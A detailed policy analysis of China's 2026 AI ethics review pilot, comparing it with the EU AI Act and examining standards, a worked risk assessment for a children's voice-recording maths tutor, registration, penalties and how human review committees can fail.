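The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also singles out high-risk systems but defines them differently. One class is AI in products that already require outside assessment under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is AI for listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

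| System | On China's re-examination list? | High-risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ranks job applicants | Not clearly | Yes |
| Model that decides who gets a loan | Not clearly | Yes |
| News app's recommendation algorithm | Probably | No, unless its purpose is to influence votes |
| Companion chatbot | Probably | Only if it reads emotions from the user's voice, face or other biometric data |
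| AI that controls a surgical robot | Yes, if highly autonomous | Yes, as part of a medical device |

The EU's list is mostly about decisions that affect a person's rights and opportunities, while China's is about emotions, public opinion and physical danger. For example, the hiring model is a standard example of a high-risk system in the EU but probably needs only the ordinary review in China, even though algorithmic discrimination was the other risk that Xinhua named as a reason for the pilot.

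China treats companion chatbots as high-risk and the EU does not, though the EU may be moving closer to China. 段 and colleagues reported in April 2026 that members of the European Parliament were pushing to class AI companions as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority had fined the companion app Replika five million euros. Even without the high-risk label, the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and it bans some manipulative systems.

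China's list has applied since December 2023. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, would have applied its high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. But in May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

For most of the listed uses, an EU developer assesses its own system against detailed requirements on data, records and human oversight, and public authorities can inspect it later. China's requirements are looser, but outside experts review listed projects unless Article 26 exempts them. The EU's duties also begin when a company puts a system on the market or into use, so they mostly don't cover earlier research and development. Chinese reviewers would examine the Hangzhou company's project before it had trained a model, while the EU rules would apply only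 once it offered the chatbot to people in the EU.

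## Turning reviews into standards, tools and certificates

Chinese reviewers can examine a project long before the EU's rules would apply to it, but they have fewer standards to judge it by. The 2026 Measures give no tests for their six criteria. For example, each committee has to decide for itself how long a company may keep a child's voice recordings, and committees in different cities may decide differently.

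MIIT acknowledged in its April commentary that companies lack the technical means, complete standards and governance tools for AI ethics work. The pilot is supposed to supply some of each. It aims to produce more than five technical standards, which 周 reported are to be based on experience from actual reviews.

姜 reported in August that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, and MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) direct work on standards for both the technology and its uses in industry. But a committee can't use a standard for datasets or hardware to decide whether a risk to schoolchildren is worth taking.

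### The two reference guides

Until the new standards exist, pilot cities use two existing guides, one on assessing AI's ethical risks and one on the ethics of generative AI. SESEC gives their subjects but not their titles or issuers. It calls them "reference standards", which suggests that a committee should consult them but may depart from them.

A developer preparing for review would need the exact titles, because other Chinese documents cover nearly the same topics. One is *生成式 AI 内容安全与伦理审查规范* (2025), a generative AI standard for content safety and ethics review from a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi. It took effect on 5 March 2026, about four weeks before the ten government bodies published the Measures.

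### Assessing one risk, step by step

A committee could adapt the method in a newer standard, YD/T 7173-2026. CAICT, MIIT's research arm, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力*). MIIT approved the standard in July 2026, so it can't be one of the "existing" guides in the May notice, and it took effect on 1 November. It covers how companies manage AI risks in general, so a committee has to add some ethical judgement of its own.

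Suppose a company in Chengdu is developing a maths tutor for 20,000 children aged 10 to 13. The children explain their reasoning aloud. The company wants to keep the recordings for a school year and use them to train later versions, but it has asked parents to agree only to the tutoring.

**Identifying the risk.** The standard's checklist groups sources of risk into categories. 宋 lists three sources under the safety of application services: failing to tell people what a model can and can't do, letting unlabelled false information spread widely, and processing personal information without consent. The tutor's training plan matches the item on consent. China's personal information law treats data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to use it.

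The company can't dismiss the issue, because the personal information law applies even though its product isn't a companion chatbot. The July rules on human-like AI exclude educational tutoring bots, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation.

A checklist only helps with risks foreseen when it was written, so a committee should also consider the project against broader types of risk. The China Center for Information Industry Development sorts AI's ethical risks into five types: infringement of people's rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control. A member going through these might ask whether the tutor understands a child with a strong Sichuan accent. If it doesn't, it will mark correct answers wrong, a problem that better consent forms won't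 fix.

The standard has four grades based on the size of the impact: severe, high, medium and low. The examples in 宋's report concern organisations. A small financial loss or some damage to reputation is low, while a halt to key business or a leak of critical data is severe. On that scale, a leak of one class's recordings might rank as low because it would do the company little harm, but an ethics committee should grade the harm to the children.

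It also has to consider likelihood, since the choice of review procedure under the 2026 Measures depends on both. The company is certain to use the recordings for training, because this is in its written plan. Theft is less likely but could expose every child at once.

**Choosing controls.** The standard matches each source of risk with the abilities a company needs to control it. It is easy to confuse controls that make harm less likely with those that limit the damage. If each child records ten minutes a week for 40 weeks, the company will hold about 133,000 hours of children's voices by the end of the school year. If it deletes each recording after a week, it will never hold more than about 3,300 hours. Deletion would reduce what a thief could take at the end of the year to one-fortieth, but it wouldn't make a break-in any harder.

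**Judging what remains.** Under the standard, a risk that is unacceptable becomes a "hidden danger" (隐患), which may be major, moderate or general. The committee might record its view of the tutor like this, with grades based on harm to the children:

| What could happen | Before controls | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains new models on recordings without parents' consent | Certain; high | Use only recordings for which a parent has given separate consent | Low, though some parents will agree without reading the form |
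| Employees listen out of curiosity | Likely; medium | Restrict access and log every playback | Low, though authorised staff can still listen |
| An outsider steals the recordings | Unlikely; severe | Delete recordings after a week | Unlikely; high, because a week of recordings is still exposed |

The theft risk is still high after the control, so the committee has to ask whether the tutor needs recordings at all. If the software can turn speech into text on the child's tablet, the company doesn't have to store recordings. If children learn just as well by typing their answers, even a small risk from recording their voices is hard to justify.

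The standard can't settle that last point because it leaves out human well-being, one of the six criteria in the Measures. Its eight headings are reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability, which together cover the other five criteria. A company could manage every listed risk well and still have a product that doesn't benefit children.

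The method produces written records that the committee can check later. A company writes one report on the risks it has assessed and another on its response to them. If it promised to delete recordings after a week, for example, the committee can ask at the follow-up review to see the oldest recording on the server.

### The planned standards

In spring 2026, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another institute under MIIT, announced plans to develop supporting standards. According to Concordia AI, these would cover ethics risk assessment, ethics committees, service centres, review procedures and reviewers' technical skills.

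Several of these could fill gaps in the Measures. A standard on committees could set a minimum number of outside members, and one on service centres could set a minimum number of full-time reviewers. A skills standard could require at least one member who can read a model's test results without help.

Risk assessment is the hardest subject to standardize. A sensible approach would be to specify the evidence, such as separate results for each affected group, and let the committee set and explain the limit for each use. A single numerical limit can't suit every use, and a standard that only required committees to "consider bias" would add nothing to the Measures.

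### Who writes them, and whether they bind

MIIT has its own committee for AI standards. The ministry's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, includes ethics, data security and the prevention of AI risks in the committee's remit. MIIT planned to invite members from AI companies, universities, institutes, industry associations and independent bodies. The plan also tasks the committee with training companies to apply its standards.

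CAICT hosts the committee's secretariat, led the work on YD/T 7173-2026, plans some of the new ethics standards and has been preparing a service centre to review projects. Reviewers at the centre would soon notice if a standard was unworkable and could tell the colleagues who wrote it. But an institute that writes the standards and then sells reviews based on them has little reason to admit that a standard is poor or that a rival's method is better. MIIT could reduce this problem by having another institute, or a few of the pilot cities, test CAICT's drafts.

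A separate national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, also works on AI. Its AI safety group met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium Tech's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report proposes eight more standards, according to Concordia AI. A company building an agent may therefore have to apply security standards from TC260 as well as ethics standards from MIIT's institutes. Unless TC260 and the institutes agree on terms, the company may have to describe the same risk twice in different words.

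Article 4 of the 2026 Measures encourages international, national, sector and association standards. Under Chinese law, only national standards can be mandatory, and many of them are just recommendations. Sector standards are always recommendations, which is what the "T" in YD/T 7173-2026 stands for. A company can therefore ignore that standard without breaking the law, although 宋 describes its contents as requirements. Association standards, like the one from Guangxi, are also voluntary.

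A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. A province could cite it in its detailed rules for ethics review, or a service centre could refuse incomplete files that don't follow it. But competition discourages companies from following it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* is a translation of the national standard on the safety of generative AI services, which advises developers to keep personal information out of training data unless they have explicit permission. According to the translator's note, the stricter parts are probably unenforceable because competition among Chinese AI companies is so fierce. The tutoring company would face the same pressure if its rivals were training on every recording they could get.

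International standards are further off. On 24 November 2026, six days before the pilot's scheduled end, Xinhua reported that China and several other countries were drafting an international guide on responding to the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. Xinhua called the guide the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The draft came too late to help the pilot's reviewers, but it could still include lessons from their cases.

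### Cases and tools

Standards give general rules, and a database of cases can show how reviewers applied them. A good entry for the tutor would record that the company wanted to keep recordings for a year, why the committee objected, what the company changed, and whether it was still deleting recordings on time at the follow-up. An entry containing only "privacy risk; approved with safeguards" would be nearly useless. The fuller entry could leave out the company's name and the details of its algorithm.

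The database should also include refusals. If cities submit only their successes, a new committee will find many examples of solved risks but no examples of projects that warranted refusal. The database will also miss projects whose developers never applied for review, so it won't be a reliable basis for estimating how common a risk is.

Xinhua reported in April that the 2026 Measures call for new technology to support ethics reviews and prevent ethical risks. According to SESEC, the pilot's planned output includes technical tools and "model applications", which probably means examples for others to copy rather than AI models. Neither Xinhua nor SESEC specifies what the tools should do.

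The timing of an ethics review limits which tools are useful. A program that measures bias in a model's answers may not be usable at the first review, because the model may not exist yet. Tools that examine data can help earlier, for instance by finding names and phone numbers in a training set or showing that it contains hardly any women over 50. Tests of the model are more useful for prototypes and at follow-up reviews. A tool that only checks whether a file is complete would save a committee's secretary some time, but it would pass a bad project if the file was well written.

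### What a certificate shows

The pilot also includes trial certification of AI ethics management systems, meaning organisations' ways of working, not their software. In this kind of certification, an outside auditor usually reads the organisation's rules, interviews staff and checks a sample of records against a standard. The auditor might look at whether the ethics committee meets, whether members with a conflict of interest leave the room, and whether anyone acts on complaints.

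The certificate shows that the organisation had a process and followed it in the records the auditor sampled, but not that any particular model is acceptable. If the tutoring company had a properly appointed committee, full minutes and well-trained staff, an auditor checking the process would find nothing wrong, even if that committee had voted to keep recordings of children's voices for a year.

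A school choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers could still reasonably prefer the certified one, because a company that loses its own records will probably also lose track of its promises. The school should then ask to see the committee's decision on the product it wants to buy.

Certification could also help a company deal with the internet regulator, because an auditor's certificate would be decent evidence that the company has the ethics management system several of the regulator's rules require. But Article 26 doesn't list certification among the grounds for skipping expert re-examination.

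### Early standards or more practice

The best argument for writing standards early is that committees are already making decisions, and without a common method each new committee has to work out its own questions. Small companies suffer most, because a start-up of thirty people can fill in a clear form but may have to pay a consultant to work out what "controllable" means for its product. A short, free standard would be one of the cheapest ways for MIIT to keep its promise of lower compliance costs for such companies. A long standard, or a certificate that customers come to expect, would raise those costs.

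The argument for waiting is that six months of practice provides very little evidence on which to base standards. Many committees were new in June, the provinces had to complete only three re-examinations each, and routine follow-ups of projects approved during the pilot mostly fall after it ends. Reviewers would know which safeguards companies had promised but not whether they worked. YD/T 7173-2026 took about three months just to go from approval to taking effect, so a standard based on October reviews could hardly have been in force by the end of November. CAICT and CESI had also announced their subjects before the reviews began. The pilot's standards are therefore likely to come more from correcting drafts that cities tried out than from lessons drawn from cases.

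Standards can already cover procedure, such as what belongs in an application file, how to record a vote and how many outsiders should sit on a committee. These decisions don't require years of evidence, and medical ethics committees have long experience with all three. Numerical limits should wait. If a standard set the lowest acceptable ratio of women's to men's success rates at 0.80, the makers of a hiring model would have a reason to stop improving it at 0.81, and a committee would find it hard to demand more.

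## Supervision, penalties and the ways a review can fail

Most AI ethics standards are voluntary, so the quality of a review depends largely on the committee. Provinces and ministries supervise the committees but get most of their information from the organisations they supervise.

### What organisations have to register

An organisation that sets up an ethics committee has 30 days to register the committee's members, charter and working rules on a national platform built by the science ministry. When a project on the re-examination list is approved, the organisation also has 30 days to register the project's plan and the results of both reviews. These deadlines come from the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, and the 2026 Measures apply them to AI. The Hangzhou company whose companion chatbot won final approval on 31 July 2026 would have had until 30 August to register its plan and results.

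The organisation must report by 31 March each year on its committee's work in the previous year and on the progress of its listed projects. Service centres must also register and report. The first annual reports to cover the pilot are therefore due in March 2027, four months after the pilot is scheduled to end.

The platform is older than the AI rules. *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册*, a user manual by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from November 2023 and describes one procedure for registering committees and another for listed projects.

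Organisations don't have to register ordinary projects. The model that ranks job applicants might appear in its committee's annual report, but neither set of Measures requires the report to name every project. A company with no committee and no listed project registers nothing, so officials can't use the platform to find such a company if it skipped review. If a committee wrongly decides that a project isn't on the re-examination list, that project stays off the platform too.

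周维佳 and colleagues argue that relying on researchers and institutions to report their own high-risk projects is neither sufficient nor realistic. They also worry about duplicate registration. The health authorities run a platform for medical research, and some provinces have their own. When a hospital and a software company work together, it isn't clear whether both must register, or where. Each extra platform adds work and creates another place where confidential plans could leak.

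### Inspections, complaints and what the public can see

Neither set of Measures specifies how often provinces or ministries should inspect a committee or how many of its files they should read. A province could comply just by checking that annual reports arrive on time. It would learn much more by choosing ten approved projects at random and reading the minutes.

In medicine, a long chain of supervisors has left most ethics review to the institutions themselves. *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China* describes national, provincial, regional and institutional committees, and says the national and provincial ones don't review projects. Hospitals also answer to several departments. 周维佳 and colleagues want the national or provincial ethics commission to coordinate inspections so that hospitals don't repeat the same one.

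Staff at the science ministry's own evaluation centre accept much of this criticism. In *中国科技伦理治理的问题挑战及对策建议*, 宋应登, 霍竹 and 邓益志 (2024) list incomplete supervision, unstandardised reviews and a shortage of specialists among the problems of Chinese science ethics. They also want the public and the news media to play a larger part.

The public can currently learn little about these reviews. The 2023 Measures direct reviewers to publish their review system and procedures, but not their decisions or reasons. Under the 2026 Measures, the science ministry shares registration data with other departments, but no article requires anyone to publish it. A parent might be able to read the voting rules of a company's review committee but not find out whether it approved an AI maths tutor that records children's voices. Companies have a fair claim to secrecy about unreleased products, but that doesn't justify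 withholding the names of committee members or the number of projects they approved, sent back and refused.

Anyone may complain about an ethics violation to the organisation running the project or to the department that supervises it. Article 31 of the 2026 Measures requires both to keep a channel open for complaints, but it sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't mention protection for the person who complains. Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law requires departments to keep a whistleblower's information secret and protect their rights, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), but it covers only reports of threats to cybersecurity. Engineers are the people most likely to know that colleagues left bad test results out of an application, but they may have no such protection if they report it.

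### What counts as a violation, and who investigates

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the main violations by developers: obtaining approval by fraud, starting a project without the required approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Committee members violate the rules if they help falsify an application, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duty. The list doesn't include honest misjudgements of risk by developers or reasonable mistakes by committees.

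The organisation investigates first. If the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion, the department above it investigates instead, and if there is no such department, the provincial science department organises the investigation. Many private companies have no department above them, so their cases would go to the science department even in a province that has put its industry department in charge of AI ethics, unless the province's detailed rules provide otherwise. For publicly funded projects, the body that manages the funding investigates.

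### Which laws carry the penalties

SESEC notes that the 2026 Measures set no penalties of their own. In China, only laws, regulations and formal ministerial rules can create administrative penalties. The science ministry classifies the 2023 Measures as a "normative document", which ranks lower, and MIIT issued the 2026 Measures as a notice. Article 32 therefore refers to four existing laws.

| Law | When it could apply to a skipped or false review | What authorities can do |
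|---|---|---|
| Science-progress law | Whenever an organisation breaks its duty to carry out ethics review | Order corrections, issue a warning or public reprimand, take back public funds, bar the organisation from publicly funded research |
| Cybersecurity Law | If the developer also failed to protect its network or to remove banned content | Fine an ordinary company up to 2 million yuan for a large data leak; up to 10 million for the gravest failures over banned content |
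| Data security law | If the developer also failed to protect its data | Order corrections and impose fines |
| Personal information law | If the developer also misused personal data | In serious cases, fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

Only the science-progress law directly addresses a failure to carry out an ethics review. Article 103 requires companies, universities and institutes to set up an ethics review process and carry out the reviews, according to the official English text, China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021).

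The penalty for breaking that duty depends on which later article applies. Article 113 covers work that breaks the rules for managing research, which seems to describe a skipped review exactly. It provides for warnings, public reprimands and the loss of public money, but no fine. Losing public money would be serious for a university that depends on grants, but a private company that has never had one could face little more than an order to carry out the review.

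Article 112 is harsher and covers work that compromises scientific ethics. If the developer made illegal gains, the authorities must stop the work and confiscate the gains. In serious cases, they can also publicize the violation and bar the developer from seeking permits for related research. For a company already selling its product, confiscation could cost far more than a reprimand.

It isn't clear whether skipping a review is enough to bring a project under Article 112. A regulator could argue that avoiding the review is itself unethical. The company could answer that its product was harmless and that it broke only a procedural rule. If the product was harmless, the company has the better argument, because Article 113 would cover little if every procedural breach came under Article 112. Article 112, the harsher of the two, applies much more clearly to forging an approval for a dangerous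 system.

### What the amended Cybersecurity Law adds

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, Article 20. Under this article, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, "improves AI ethical norms" and strengthens risk monitoring. The article doesn't require developers to do anything, and none of the provisions on fines in the law's chapter on liability refers to it.

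The amendment did raise fines for poor security. An ordinary company that failed to protect its network used to face a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary of the changes. The maximum is now 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. If someone stole the maths tutor's recordings because the company hadn't secured them, this fine could apply even if a committee had approved the project. A company that skipped the review but kept its data safe would not be fined under this provision.

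### Has anyone been punished?

The best-known Chinese case of a false ethics review is that of He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and had used forged ethics papers. In 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Illegal medical practice has no obvious equivalent for chatbot developers.

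Neither SESEC nor Geopolitechs cites an AI case that led to punishment in its account of the 2026 Measures, but the rules had only just come out when they wrote. 周维佳 and colleagues, writing after the 2023 Measures, urged authorities to investigate and punish more violations of science ethics in general.

The best reason for caution is the same authors' warning about a cycle familiar in Chinese regulation, in which strict control kills an activity and relaxing it brings chaos (一管就死、一放就乱). Heavy fines in the first year might also lead companies to hide doubtful projects instead of submitting them. These are good reasons to be lenient with a start-up that misread the rules, but not with a company that forged an approval.

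### What surveys of ethics committees have found

There is little direct evidence on AI ethics committees in China. 夏婷, 王黎琦 and 葛海涛 (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 research and innovation organisations across science. They found some progress, but also ineffective reviews, a lack of regular training and weak monitoring of risks. They also found that companies urgently needed to improve their ability to manage ethics.

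周维佳 and colleagues wrote in 2024, before the 2026 Measures, that most companies and institutes in AI and similar fields had no ethics committee, and that some knew they should form one but avoided doing so. This was their judgement, not a count.

Researchers have looked more closely at medical committees. *Performance of IRBs in China* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 757 committee staff and medical researchers recruited through groups on the messaging app WeChat. Respondents scored 45 features of a committee from 1 to 7, once for how much each mattered and once for how well it described their own committee. Committee staff gave average scores of 6.27 for importance and 5.75 for their own committee, while researchers gave 6.21 and 5.80.

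On these figures, medical committees are useful but fall somewhat short of what people want. The scores are probably too generous, because the respondents knew the committees well and many were rating their own work. A survey like this also can't detect risks that everyone on a committee missed. Finding those would require having independent reviewers assess old files and comparing their decisions with the originals.

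The results may not apply to AI. Most respondents worked in hospitals, 84% had received ethics training in the previous three years, and 78% had an independent ethics office. A software company that formed its first committee in June 2026 probably had neither an independent office nor seven trained members.

### When the committee depends on its employer

A committee that can't say no to its employer will usually show signs of this in its minutes. It may approve projects soon after an executive announces a launch date, or its members may raise an objection at one meeting and drop it at the next without new evidence. A lack of refusals is a weaker sign, since a good committee may persuade teams to fix their projects before the vote, but a committee that has never asked for a change either is probably not reviewing projects properly.

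AI ethics reviews could fail in the same ways that some medical ones have. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* reports superficial reviews and a lack of independence at some Chinese institutions, particularly small and private ones. Researchers pressure committees that have little standing in their institution, and in private organisations investors do too. 周维佳 and colleagues add that grant deadlines lead some committees to approve applications without a proper review, and that some of these projects never get one afterwards.

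In the survey by Liu and colleagues, committee staff rated their committees 5.89 for absence of bias, the highest score among eight themes. That is mildly reassuring, though people are poor judges of their own bias.

The rules require outside members and make members with a conflict of interest step aside. Liu and colleagues suggest a public register of members' interests, which would let the public check for conflicts. But a company chooses its own outside members and can decline to renew their terms. Researchers in the survey also put little value on outside members, rating having more than one member of the public as the least important of the 45 features.

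A case from the United States shows how little outside members can do without legal power. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with the weapon. Axon then announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned and the company paused the project. Axon's board could only advise, whereas a project refused by a Chinese committee may not legally start. A Chinese committee therefore has more formal power, but its members also have more reason to expect pressure before they vote.

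Supporters can point to the second review, which 周维佳 and colleagues welcome as a move from institutions deciding for themselves to experts deciding. This answers the criticism well for a companion chatbot, because outsiders will read its file. But the hiring model probably isn't on the list for second review, so its maker's committee makes the final decision.

### When the file hides or misjudges the risk

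An applicant can mislead reviewers without writing anything false. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of looking fair in any test by luck. A company that runs ten independent tests has about a 65% chance of getting at least one good result, and it could submit only that one.

The applicant may also be honestly mistaken, as engineers can be about gaps in a CV. The committee then gets the same misleading file as it would if the applicant had lied.

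Reviewers should be suspicious of a risk section that would fit any project or reports only successful tests. They can also compare the application with what the company tells customers. If the company promises employers in a brochure that the model "predicts loyalty", but describes it in the application as a tool that only checks qualifications, the committee has reason to pause and ask why the descriptions differ.

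The best safeguard is to make the applicant list every test it ran, including the failures, and hand over the raw results of a few that the committee picks. The 2023 Measures allow a committee to ask for this material but don't give it the right to search the applicant's computers, so a dishonest applicant can leave a test off the list.

周维佳 and colleagues explain that researchers need approved projects and good results for promotion, and may conceal risks to get them. Fraud is a violation, and the applicant has signed a promise to follow the rules. Both deter applicants who think a colleague might reveal the fraud, but neither prevents honest misjudgement, which is probably more common and which only a well-informed reviewer can catch.

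### When a service centre needs clients

A centre that depends on fees could attract clients by being lenient. Officials might notice that it approves nearly everything within a few days, or that companies from other cities choose it over their local centre. Neither would prove leniency, because a centre may also attract clients by doing good reviews.

The more serious danger is that a company refused by one centre could take the same project to another. The 2026 Measures don't forbid this. The 2023 Measures require an application to describe any previous ethics reviews of the project, which would alert the new centre. But the 2026 Measures leave that item out of their list of documents, so a centre that works only from the newer list might never ask for it. Provinces could restore the item by adding one sentence to their detailed rules.

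Provincial authorities and ministries supervise the centres and can see their annual reports. If those reports gave the number of refusals and the reasons for them, an unusually lenient centre would stand out. However, the supervisor may be the same department that set the centre up, and it would be reluctant to announce that its own project had failed.

Geopolitechs defends the service model, arguing that it turns ethics into a capability companies can buy. That helps a company of thirty people, and competition between centres could also make them cheaper and quicker. But the benefit disappears if centres compete by asking the fewest questions. AI centres have not operated long enough for anyone to know which kind of competition will prevail.

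### When reviewers can't judge the technology

Some poor projects have impressive numbers. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and a company reports that its diagnostic system is 95% accurate. A system that declared every patient healthy would be just as accurate but would miss every sick patient. A reviewer who doesn't know to ask how many sick patients the system found could easily approve such a system.

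The minutes usually reveal this weakness. Members discuss the wording of the consent form at length and accept the test results without a question.

Lack of skill is among the best-documented problems of medical ethics committees. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* found 14 studies that described problems with ethics review. Six reported that members lacked the necessary ability, and six reported faults in the committee's size or make-up. These are counts of studies, so they don't show how many committees have the problems. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, committee staff saw the widest gaps between ideal and reality in competence and fair procedure, at 0.63 points each.

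Neither set of Measures requires a committee's AI specialist to pass a test. An outside adviser helps only if the committee realises it needs one, and Liu and colleagues identified seeking outside help as one of the weak points.

Ethics training may help. People who had received it in the previous three years rated their committees higher than those who hadn't, though well-run hospitals may simply train more of their staff. Wei Yiming, the industry expert Yao quotes, believes that rules need technical support and wants companies and universities to develop tools for explaining models and detecting deepfakes. Such tools would make a good reviewer faster, but the committee in the disease example only needed a member who would ask about the sick patients.

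### When the project changes after approval

A company that retrains its model every week will have produced about 52 new versions by an annual follow-up review, and the committee may have approved only the version that preceded them. Most of the changes will be trivial, but the company may also have added a new source of data or started selling to a different kind of customer.

To catch this, the committee can compare the approved plan with the running version. Better still, its approval can list the changes the developer must report at once, such as new personal data, a new group of users, or a fall in accuracy beyond a set amount for any group. Working outside the approved scope is a violation, so a clear scope also makes the rule easier to enforce. However, this check is weakened because the developer decides whether a change is worth reporting.

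Ethics follow-up has been poor in medicine. 周维佳 and colleagues complain that institutions take the first review seriously and neglect later ones. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* lists ignored follow-ups among the faults it found. An AI ethics committee has more to check after the first review, because software changes faster than a drug trial's plan.

Geopolitechs calls this continuing supervision "dynamic regulation", and Wei praises the Measures for taking account of AI's rapid iteration. The rules support both assessments, but experience in medicine gives little reason to expect that committees will find time for follow-ups.

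### When the review never reaches the product

A research team might get approval for a small study of how a model ranks CVs. Two years later, the sales department might offer 500 employers a product based on that model. If nobody treats the product as a new development project, or as a change to the old one, the committee's review will have protected only the people in the study.

The gap is visible when a product's purpose or users differ from those in the approval. A company can close it by releasing only products that someone can match to a current approval. The 2026 Measures don't require this, and they probably don't apply to an employer who buys the finished model and uses it badly.

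Chongqing's 2024 guide has a wider scope and might cover both the seller and the employer, but other provinces don't have to copy it. The science-progress law also helps a little, because its ban on unethical work includes commercialisation. Authorities can use the ban after a harmful product appears, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the product first.

SESEC presents ethics review as a complement to China's existing controls on AI services. That is fair for a popular chatbot, because the internet regulator's filing rules also apply. But the hiring model is used inside companies and has little power to shape public opinion, so it may never need filing. In that case, its only independent check could be the ethics review of a prototype that no employer used.

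## What the pilot has produced and how to judge it

Outsiders can't yet tell how often reviews in the pilot cities failed in these ways, because few details have reached the national news. On 26 August, day 87 of the 183-day pilot, vice-minister Xin Guobin said that MIIT was organising several cities to carry out ethics reviews and services. Xinhua's English report, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), doesn't name the cities or give the number of reviews. A fuller account, 胡伊文's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026), includes the remark in a short list of achievements in AI governance. The list also includes the nearly 200 AI standards, which aren't results of the pilot.

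A limited search of Chinese-language news in early December found no later official statement on the pilot's progress. It also found no count of completed reviews, list of new service centres, standard credited to the pilot, closing report, extension or national roll-out. The search did not cover the websites of MIIT, the provinces or the cities, which may already have published some of this.

The lack of news is weak evidence of how the pilot went. The cities' closing reports weren't due until after 30 November. In late 2024, Australia had 21 government agencies test a draft tool for assessing the impact of AI projects. Its Digital Transformation Agency announced the report on that trial about a year later, in November 2025 (DTA 2025). MIIT would also have more to remove before publishing, because many of the Chinese files describe companies' unreleased products, while the Australian tool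 was for public servants' own projects.

### Ethics work outside the pilot

Other Chinese bodies also worked on AI ethics in the pilot's last week, and their work could easily be mistaken for a result of the pilot. On 30 November, the science ministry published an ethics guideline for research and development on intelligent robots, written by an expert subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温竞华, 2026) doesn't connect the guideline with MIIT's programme.

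The guideline could still help the pilot's reviewers, especially with emotional dependence. Under the guideline, developers of robots for long-term companionship should assess whether users will become attached and find it hard to leave, and should give them a way to end the relationship. Developers must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. A committee can check for such optimisation by asking which results the engineers reward in training and which figures the sales team reports to its managers.

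The guideline is meant as a reference for institutions and researchers, 谷业凯 (2026) reported in the People's Daily article *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*, so a committee can't treat every departure from it as a violation. It is also about robots, so the makers of the Hangzhou companion chatbot could argue that it doesn't apply to their product, which has no body, although users might become as attached to the chatbot as they would to a robot.

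Three days earlier, scholars had founded the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics at Fudan University. Its first president, the computer scientist Mei Hong, said it would work on ethical norms and standards, give professional advice and train people (温竞华 and 樊相龙, 2026, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*). This work could help cities that are short of reviewers. But the 2022 Opinions had called for such a society four years before the pilot.

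### The July action plan

MIIT also promoted AI ethics abroad while the pilot was running. It helped guide the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, which was released on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls on countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life, sort risks by type and level, develop agile governance, and encourage cooperation between companies along the supply chain. It builds on two United Nations documents, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact.

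MIIT promised to work with international organisations on the plan and to focus on helping developing countries build their ability to govern AI. It will also encourage companies and researchers to share open-source tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and correcting bias. Such tools would be useful to an ethics committee under any country's rules.

It is less clear whether China is offering its own review system as a model. The Chinese-language report *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (周圆 and 杨有宗, 2026) calls the plan an important public good that China is providing to the world. "Agile governance" is also MIIT's name for the pilot's reporting network. But the plan calls for countries to act according to their own conditions, and neither Xinhua report mentions ethics committees, service centres, expert re-examination or the pilot. On this evidence, China is offering a general framework and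 some of its vocabulary without asking others to copy its review procedure.

The training for developing countries could change that. Foreign officials who ask how to run an ethics review will probably hear most about China's approach, because it is the one the trainers know. The trainers would have had little evidence to show when the plan came out in July, because the pilot was only on its 47th day. Xin said in August that many countries had responded positively to the plan, but 胡伊文's report doesn't name any of them.

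### Targets that count activity

The pilot's known targets, from technical standards to expert re-examinations, are outputs, meaning things a programme makes or does. Outcomes are the changes that result, such as a company dropping a harmful feature or a committee catching a fault it would have missed a year earlier.

A province could meet every target without improving any decisions. It could open a centre, send three projects to the experts and contribute to a standard, but if all three companies had already dealt with the risks, the reviews would change nothing. In the invented example of the hiring model, by contrast, the review had a measurable outcome, a much smaller gap between men and women.

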